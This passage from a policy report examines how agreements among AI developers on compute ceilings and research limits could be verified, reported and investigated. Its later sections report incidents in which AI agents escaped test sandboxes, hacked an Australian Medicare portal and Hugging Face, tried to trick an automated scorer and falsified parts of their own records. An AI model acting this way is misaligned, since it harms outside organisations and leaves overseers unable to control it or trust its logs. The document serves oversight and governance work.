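Developers that want an agreement next year probably don't need to wait for any of this. A contract could give an auditor access to job records, cloud bills and power readings, and the right to question engineers. The auditor would then catch carelessness and clumsy cheating, but perhaps not a developer willing to falsify its records systematically.

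### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares a developer's declared workloads with the total its chips could have done, and it is the main way to find work missing from the log. If the 100,000 chips from the earlier examples run for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% of their rating, the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the developer's log adds up to only 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or a tenth of the work, is missing from it. By the usual estimate, this is enough to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 26 trillion tokens. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size. The missing tenth would exceed the limit in two of them (10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP) and fall far below the limit in the other two (10²⁷ FLOP).

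The weak point in the calculation is the 40% utilization figure. A developer could declare 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and say that its chips achieved only 36% of their rating, in which case no compute would appear to be missing. This might be true, because chips spend time waiting for data and sometimes fail. If an auditor can establish only that utilization was between 38% and 42%, the total is uncertain by 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the hidden tenth. Baker and colleagues list better utilization estimates among the problems researchers still have to solve. Until those estimates improve, auditors can use compute accounting to rule out a large secret run on known chips much more confidently than a small one.

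The accounts also cover only the listed chips, so a developer could do the same hidden work on 10,000 chips at an undeclared site. A site of that size would be about the smallest that the satellite test reliably identified.

### Research that needs few chips

Rules such as Anthropic's 14-day wait restrict what a developer may work on, and the restricted work may use very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports an analysis of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of these innovations required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total, to develop. The hidden tenth in the example would be enough for about 31,000 projects of that size. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

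Some ideas take more compute to test, however. Many methods that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to try them at a scale that is easier to notice. An auditor who reviews the code of every large training run could therefore look for undeclared methods. This would make the results of the research harder to use, though it wouldn't reveal where the research took place.

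Scher catalogues 28 ways of checking on research or discouraging forbidden work. For known developers, several of them would fit into ordinary office routines:

- Researchers register their plans in advance, and a reviewer decides which side of the line each project falls on.
- An AI system reads the company's code and experiment logs and passes only suspicious items to a human, so that outsiders see fewer trade secrets.
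- Five or more employees from different divisions sign periodic statements that no forbidden research is going on.
- Outsiders test new models for improvements that the declared compute and research don't explain.

Registering plans wouldn't stop a developer from cheating, but it would make a claim to have mistaken the work for safety research much less believable. Signed statements require little effort, but Scher concedes that they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. An unexplained improvement in a model's abilities is only a reason to investigate further, because nobody can predict those abilities precisely from the model's training.

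The most useful evidence about the 14-day wait would be the record of what Anthropic's newest model did inside the company during it. A reviewer could search that record for work on the next model's training code. As AI systems take over more research, such records will cover more of it. Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees. But an AI system that does research is easy to copy, and a copy running on unmonitored chips leaves nothing in the company's records. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify limits on research, and proposes them for governments, which, unlike competing companies, could make the research a crime.

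### Who used the model?

When a developer breaches a model-access commitment by locking out an evaluator, the evaluator knows immediately. A promise to withhold a model is harder to check. The developer's logs show which accounts used the model, when, and with what prompts, but not who was behind each account. If someone has copied the weights and is running the model elsewhere, the logs don't record that use.

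In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and of training their own models on the answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which wouldn't look strange for a busy customer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts, many of which sent variations of the same request, shared payment methods or were active in a coordinated pattern. It identified the companies using internet addresses and other technical data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, the accounts it linked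 to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This is quite detailed evidence of coordination, but all of it comes from the accuser, Anthropic, which described the data without publishing the logs. No court or outside investigator appears to have tested the claims. Logs can show what Claude sent out, but proving that a rival trained a model on those answers would require examining the rival's training data.

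It is also unclear what should count as illegitimate distillation. Developers normally use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and Fortune (2026) covered the accusations partly as a dispute over what counts as standard practice. Anthropic based its complaint on its terms of service and its refusal to sell access in China. The three companies had made no promises to other developers under a pacing agreement, so they didn't breach one even if every accusation is true. An agreement that banned training on rivals' outputs would have to specify how much is allowed, since even ordinary use of a rival's model for coding leaves some of its output in a developer's files.

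Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. This should help with detection, because one network of accounts may buy access from several companies, each of which sees only part of the network's activity.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can notice things that no sensor measures, such as a project nobody will discuss. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first arrangements after their September promises differ considerably.

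In October, Anthropic began giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need its permission to publish.

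On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of these agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Size or length | What it examines | Limits on publication |
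|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
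| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI may request other redactions |

METR will also work at OpenAI, but mainly on misbehaviour in one very large training run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. This makes Goodfire closer to a contractor than an inspector.

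Transluce says its access isn't comparable to the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. OpenAI plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which will be a better test of Altman's promise than a six-week pilot.

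For a pacing agreement, the bigger problem is that nobody has asked these evaluators to look for breaches. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR's job at Anthropic is broader, but Anthropic withholds details of model architecture. If the withheld details include the number of parameters, METR can't use the standard formula to estimate how much compute a training run took, and would have to estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. An agreement would need to explicitly give evaluators the compute records and require them to check those records.

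They would also need enough time. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated with a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or incomplete. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.)

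An evaluator's independence depends partly on its financial ties to the developer. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, and the two also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have such ties. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI can reject the staff Transluce proposes and decides whether to grant its requests for more access.

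In May, before it began working inside Anthropic, METR (2026) published a review of the company's report on the risks of AI-run research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. This is some evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it inside access, though the real test will be a finding that costs Anthropic money.

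### Interviews and whistleblowers

An auditor can ask several engineers separately what they worked on last month and compare their answers with the job records. Baker and colleagues rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple, with plenty of precedent, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or convincing those people are.

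A secret training run is much more likely to be reported if many employees know about it. If 50 employees know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. With ten employees, it is about 18%. (These figures assume that employees decide independently, which colleagues rarely do.) Whistleblowing will therefore become less reliable if AI agents take over work that once needed a large team.

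A reward could raise each employee's 2% chance of reporting a breach. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, protects their anonymity and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Developers could fund similar rewards from the damages owed by any developer that breaches the agreement.

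Employees also have to believe that they can talk safely. In October OpenAI fired three staff members who had worked on safety. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the company as saying they broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

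The terms of Apollo's pilot won't reassure employees who want to report their company much. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The evaluators can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A company has understandable reasons to control who discusses its secrets, but an employee who wants to report the company can't use a channel that involves it. Under an agreement between developers, staff should be able to contact the auditor directly and anonymously.

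### Why an alarm is not proof

Suppose that developers break the compute ceiling in 5% of quarters. A test catches 80% of these breaches, and it also raises an alarm in 5% of the quarters in which nothing is wrong. That sounds like a good test, but fewer than half of its alarms would be real. Out of 1,000 quarterly checks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 40 | 10 | 50 |
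| No breach | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 87.5 alarms, or about 46%, come from a breach. The test falsely flags only a small share of quarters without a breach, but there are nineteen times as many of these as quarters with one. If breaches occurred in only 1% of quarters, about 14% of alarms would be real. Under an effective agreement, most alarms would therefore be false because there would be few breaches to find.

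Five developers, each checked quarterly, would go through 20 checks a year and could expect one or two alarms in total. If the parties automatically imposed a penalty after every alarm, they would punish innocent companies more often than guilty ones, and a company that expects this will probably not sign the agreement. An alarm still justifies questions, a second look at the logs or, in a serious case, a visit to the data centre.

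An alarm is much more likely to be real if a second, equally accurate test confirms it, provided the two tests' errors are independent. Of the 40 real alarms, 32 would also set off the second test, compared with only about 2.4 of the 47.5 false ones, so about 93% of double alarms would be real. However, the two tests together would miss 18 of the 50 breaches instead of 10. Power readings and an engineer's account of her week are probably independent enough, but two calculations based on the same job records would repeat any mistake in them.

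## What should be reported, to whom and how fast?

A developer will usually know about its own breach before an auditor does, so an agreement that gets developers to report themselves will need less investigation. Speed also matters because an excess can grow quickly. The 100,000 chips from the earlier examples perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so a developer that keeps running them after passing the sample ceiling of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP adds another 3.5% of the ceiling in three days and 17% in fifteen. The sample compute clause gives a developer ten days to report a small excess but doesn't specify when the ten days begin.

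### Incident reports and breach notices

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose that an AI agent escapes from a test environment:

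- **Incident response** is the work of stopping the agent, repairing the damage and finding the cause. It starts at once, and the developer's own staff usually lead it.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria. A law or an agreement normally requires it.
- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange of warnings and lessons. Through it, other developers might hear about the flaw that let the agent out and fix the same flaw in their own systems.

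In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that the agreement's first year led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't describe any. Its *Progress Update* announces plans to try sharing with developers outside the group.

This agreement would not help much with a broken promise such as a compute overrun, because it covers only weaknesses, threats and capabilities. It also lets members use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, which don't include holding another member to its commitments.

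A pacing agreement would need a breach notice, in which a party tells the others, directly or through an auditor, that it has broken its promise or may have done so. The notice would go to the companies that relied on the promise. Incident reports are mainly about harm and go to a government, which might not want to hear about a training run that exceeds an agreed ceiling, since the run may harm nobody. If thieves copied a model that a developer had promised to withhold, the developer might have to send both a breach notice and an incident report.

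Near-misses should be treated more leniently. The Forum recommends voluntary reporting for them, because too broad a reporting duty makes serious cases harder to spot and discourages early warnings. In a compute agreement, a near-miss might be a job that an automatic limit stopped just below the ceiling. Reports of such jobs would be useful to the parties, but they would stop receiving them if the auditor treated each one as an admission of a breach. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, since they would have to file any compulsory reports, but ceasefire monitors also find that too many trivial complaints make serious ones harder to spot.

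### Existing deadlines

Several laws and one code already set deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | When the first report is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | (a) Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; (b) a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights; (c) a death; (d) other serious harm to people, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | (a) 2 days; (b) 5 days; (c) 10 days; (d) 15 days |
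| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, to an agency that can act |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same events as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
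| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content and misuse by users | The relevant authorities | Promptly; no fixed number of days |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | The national data protection authority | 72 hours |

The EU code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

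The code also requires the fullest reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer must give the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. It must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submit a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the records for five years. California requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The state exempts these reports from its public records law, and EU officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

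None of these rules would cover a compute overrun or a developer that locks out an evaluator. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but not to report when they fail to do so.

The rules do slightly better when the wrong people get hold of a model. The EU code covers stolen weights even if no one is hurt, but California's law covers them only if someone is killed or injured. Unauthorised use of a model is harder to fit under these rules. In April, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached its restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems. California's rule probably wouldn't apply to that, and the EU's would apply only if the breach was serious enough. If Anthropic had promised other developers to keep Mythos within a named group, those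 developers would have wanted to know on the first day.

Companies had promised little beyond what the law required. In a comparison from around the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies.

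### When should the clock have started?

Two cases from 2026 show how much it matters which event starts a reporting deadline. In both, AI models broke into other organisations' computers. Neither breached an agreement between developers, but the delays would matter just as much under such an agreement.

| | OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A model gained access | 19 June | April, at the earliest |
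| The developer had found evidence | By 12 August | 23–24 July |
| The developer notified those affected | 10 September | 27 July |
| The public learned of it | 24 September | 30 July |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages the government gave to parliament. OpenAI was using an internal agent, without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs, and it emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September.

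The total delay was 83 days. The first 54 were a failure of monitoring, because OpenAI could not report a break-in it had not noticed. The other 29 were a reporting delay. Any deadline should count from the day a reviewer first flagged the run, or from 12 August at the latest. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, and OpenAI would have missed both by weeks. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI may have used some of that time to establish what the agent had taken, since its email said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, but it could have told the agency about the break-in first and about the records later.

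California's deadline would not have helped, because nobody died or was injured. The EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits this case better, but it is debatable whether the code covers an internal agent that hacks a website in Australia.

The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency took until 15 September to confirm that the vulnerability existed. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. A reporting rule therefore needs a named recipient who must acknowledge the notice, and a label that distinguishes a break-in from a weakness that someone might exploit.

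Anthropic acted much faster once it started looking. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The same day, Anthropic found signs that Claude models had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified intrusions into three organisations. It notified them on 27 July, except for one that it still hadn't managed to reach when it published its account.

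If the clock started with the first suspicion on 23 July, Anthropic took four days, which would meet a five-day deadline and miss a 72-hour one. If it started with confirmation on 24 July, Anthropic may have met both. (The deadlines in the table are for telling governments, so this compares only the speed.)

It is harder to decide whether the reporting deadline should have run from April. Anthropic held the records of these tests all along, and in all four runs that broke into one company, the model's written reasoning eventually included the conclusion that the target was real. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, it found the first signs of trouble in one day, so an earlier search would probably have taken little effort. Anthropic also concedes that real-time monitoring would have helped. Still, a deadline that runs from when evidence first enters a company's records would put almost every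 developer in breach before anyone there knew of a problem. A fairer rule would require developers to search their records at set intervals, and would count the deadline from the day a competent search would have found the evidence.

The affected organisations couldn't have reported the intrusions themselves. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed them, and Albanese ordered investigators to find out why the government's systems had not detected the one there. Other parties to a compute agreement would find a breach even harder to detect, because a rival's overrun leaves no trace on their computers. If a compute breach went unreported for 83 days, as the Medicare intrusion did, the 100,000 chips could do about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a quarter's allowance under the sample clause.

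### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The published descriptions don't define "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who the contacts on each side will be.

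In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would promptly notify each other of serious incidents involving their own countries' models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He didn't give a start date, and VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was working yet. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, President Trump announced that the two countries would also set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

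Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover serious accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital could be another. A quick message could then persuade the other government that it wasn't under deliberate attack. None of these descriptions includes a company exceeding a compute ceiling.

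Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Medicare case supports him, because OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify the agency and the news took another nine to reach the prime minister's office. If the portal had been Chinese and the news had moved as slowly, a hotline between the two leaders would have been useless for at least 38 days after OpenAI found the intrusion.

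### Suspicion or confirmed fact?

A developer that has to report only confirmed breaches can delay its report by delaying the confirmation. Requiring reports of suspected breaches avoids this but produces false alarms. In the earlier example with five developers, the tests set off one or two alarms a year, and fewer than half were real. An auditor could easily handle a few more notices from the developers themselves, so requiring reports on suspicion is practical for a compute agreement. A law that covers every AI product in a country might produce thousands of these reports.

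The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if developers are expected to have found the root cause by then. Agreements should therefore require less information at first. European data protection law lets a company report what it knows within 72 hours and supply the rest in stages. The parties should also agree that a first notice isn't an admission, or their lawyers will want to confirm every fact before sending one.

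### Does leniency produce more reports?

The best-known evidence comes from aviation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it passes on the lessons.

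The FAA still investigates violations it learns about in other ways, but it waives the penalty if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. NASA received roughly 5,000 reports a year at first and about 100,000 a year by the late 2010s.

Leniency can't explain all of this growth, since air traffic increased and electronic forms made reporting easier. An earlier experiment isolates the effect of leniency somewhat better. In 1968 the FAA promised not to punish anyone who reported a near-collision in the air. Reports rose sharply, and they appear to have fallen again after the promise lapsed at the end of 1971.

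Pilots gain nothing by flying at the wrong altitude, but a developer that exceeds a compute ceiling may get a better model. The aviation evidence therefore supports leniency for accidental breaches, such as those caused by a scheduling fault, more than for deliberate ones.

Price-fixing is a closer comparison for deliberate cheating. The US Justice Department has offered leniency to companies that confess to a cartel since 1978, but at first it had discretion over each case and received about one application a year. In 1993 it made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and possible once an investigation was under way. Applications rose to more than one a month. The department also increased its prosecutions and penalties in those years, so the new rules probably explain only part of the rise.

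Much of the pressure on cartel members to confess comes from the fear that another member will confess first. A developer that secretly exceeds its compute ceiling usually has no accomplice, but its engineers could go to the auditor. The parties could create similar pressure by granting leniency only if the developer reports the breach before the auditor asks about it or an employee reveals it. The penalty shouldn't be reduced so much that a developer can plan to exceed the ceiling and confess on time. The extra compute should still be deducted from the developer's next allowance, and the parties could limit leniency to one breach a year.

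### Lawsuits and trade secrets

A breach notice could become evidence in a lawsuit. The parties can promise not to sue one another over a prompt and honest notice, but only legislation could stop a shareholder or an injured outsider from suing, or a court from demanding the document. Under American law, the reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations already can't be used in most lawsuits, though patients can still use their medical records. A similar law for AI developers should protect the notice but leave the underlying computer logs available, or a company could hide evidence by attaching it to a notice.

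Developers will also worry that a notice giving the size of an overrun and the purpose of the training run could reveal their plans to competitors. A neutral recipient helps, as NASA does in aviation. The auditor could receive the full account and tell the other parties only who exceeded the ceiling, by roughly how much and whether the work has stopped. NASA can also conceal who reported, but with five developers the others would often guess, and they need the name anyway to judge whether a party keeps exceeding its ceiling.

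The following illustrative clause combines these choices and would replace the ten-day limit in the sample compute clause.

> A Party shall notify the Auditor within 72 hours after any manager, or anyone who keeps or reviews its records, has reasonable grounds to suspect that the Party has exceeded the ceiling or broken a rule on access to a model. The first notice shall state what happened, when, and roughly how much compute or which model it involved, and is not an admission. The Party shall send weekly updates and, within 30 days, a full account, including the cause. Each Party shall review its compute and access records every week. If it misses a review that would have raised the suspicion, the 72 hours run from the day that review was due. Within 24 hours of a notice, the Auditor shall tell the other Parties who sent it and the nature and approximate size of the suspected breach, but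 nothing about the model's design, code or data.

In the earlier example, a scheduling fault put a developer 8% over the ceiling. If the engineer reviewing the records notices the excess at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Friday to tell the Auditor that it used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP too much and has stopped the job. It can explain the fault later. If the engineer instead skips that week's review and finds the excess a month afterwards, the notice will already be more than three weeks late.

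## Who would investigate a suspected breach, and how?

A breach notice is the developer's own account, so someone else has to check it. If a rival or an employee raised the suspicion, the developer may deny that anything happened. No agreement between AI developers yet provides for an investigation. The nearest precedent is the inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though OpenAI had already admitted the intrusion and invited the investigators.

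### Who may open an investigation?

The parties could agree to investigate every alarm. This would be simple, but more than half of the alarms in the earlier example were false, so the investigators would spend most of their time on innocent developers. The parties could instead let any party demand an investigation. A developer might then demand one to slow down a competitor, or nobody might ever demand one, just as no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The auditor could also open cases itself. It has no product to sell, but it might be slow to look into a breach that its own checks had missed.

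It seems best to combine these. An alarm, a tip or a complaint would at first lead only to written questions, with two days to answer. If the answers didn't resolve the matter, the auditor or any party could open a formal investigation, which the uninvolved parties could stop only by a unanimous vote. If one of five developers accused another, for example, the other three would all have to vote to stop the investigation. A party that made a plainly abusive demand would pay the costs.

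### Who should investigate?

A joint commission would have one representative from each developer and perhaps a neutral chair. Its members would understand the technology and could settle what the agreement means, as the American and Soviet commissioners did with the SA-5 radar. But they would make poor investigators. They would have to read a competitor's training records, which contain the secrets it most wants to keep from them, and their employers would gain if the competitor had to slow down. They might also go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment later.

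An independent investigator would be a person or firm that works for none of the parties. The parties should choose the investigator when they sign the agreement, because it is much easier to agree on one before anyone knows who will be accused. They would have to pay a retainer even in years when no breach was suspected. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. The investigator's powers would come only from the contract, so if a developer refused access, the investigator would have to ask an arbitrator or a court to order it.

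A government agency can legally demand documents and testimony. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It determines an accident's "probable cause" and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write regulations. American law also bars lawyers from using its final report in a lawsuit for damages, although they may use the facts its investigators collected. These limits give witnesses less reason to hide mistakes.

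The NTSB lets the companies involved supply experts, because they know their own machines best, but it excludes those companies from the analysis of the cause. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash in California because the company had published information about the crash before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and takes one to two years to finish an investigation.

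The Cyber Safety Review Board attempted something similar for hacking. The Biden administration created it by executive order in 2021 and filled it with officials and private experts. The last of its three completed reviews, published in April 2024, covered how hackers linked to China stole American officials' emails from Microsoft's systems. The board called the intrusion preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft had published an account of how the hackers probably got a crucial key, but it had no direct evidence for this and corrected the account only after the board repeatedly asked about it. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stepped aside from that review because Google competes with Microsoft.

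The board had serious weaknesses. It couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, so it depended on cooperation. The executive order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, which had reached several federal agencies, but the board never published a review of it. Congress had never written the board into law, which made it easy to end. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and the board does not appear to have resumed work.

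| | Joint commission | Independent investigator | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to get evidence | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the contract grants | Legal orders, if a law provides for them |
| Risk to trade secrets | High, because competitors see the records | Lower, with strict confidentiality | Lower, but officials may share records with other agencies |
| Likely speed | Fast for questions, slow for disputed facts | Weeks, if already under contract | Months or years |
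| Main danger | Bias or mutual leniency | Refusal by the accused | Politics, or no agency with the right powers |

An independent investigator seems the best choice for establishing facts, and a joint commission for answering questions about an agreement's wording. Government support would still be valuable. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that, according to experts, the labs want neutral, government-backed verification that holds every company to the same rules at the same time. But no American agency appears to have the job of checking private compute agreements, and developers may have to wait years for one that does.

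### The inquiries into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of exercises, some of which had no solution. The agents were supposed to work alone and without open internet access. Many found ways around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents and informed Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

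Three reports followed. Hugging Face published its report on 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a 91-page joint report, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the outside investigators' access. On 29 July, two METR employees and one from Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what the agents were trying to do and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free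 computing credit. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

At first the investigators didn't get enough records. OpenAI selected and provided about 80 records of individual agents' work, then provided about 200 more. During the second visit, the investigators tested whether these records were complete. They drew 100 random messages between agents, found 15 about the attack, and could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in their records. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 records, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could trace 93 to the exact action that had produced them.

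The joint report found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most seem to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting false solutions. The agents also falsified small parts of their own records, apparently to fool the scorer. Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt 2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

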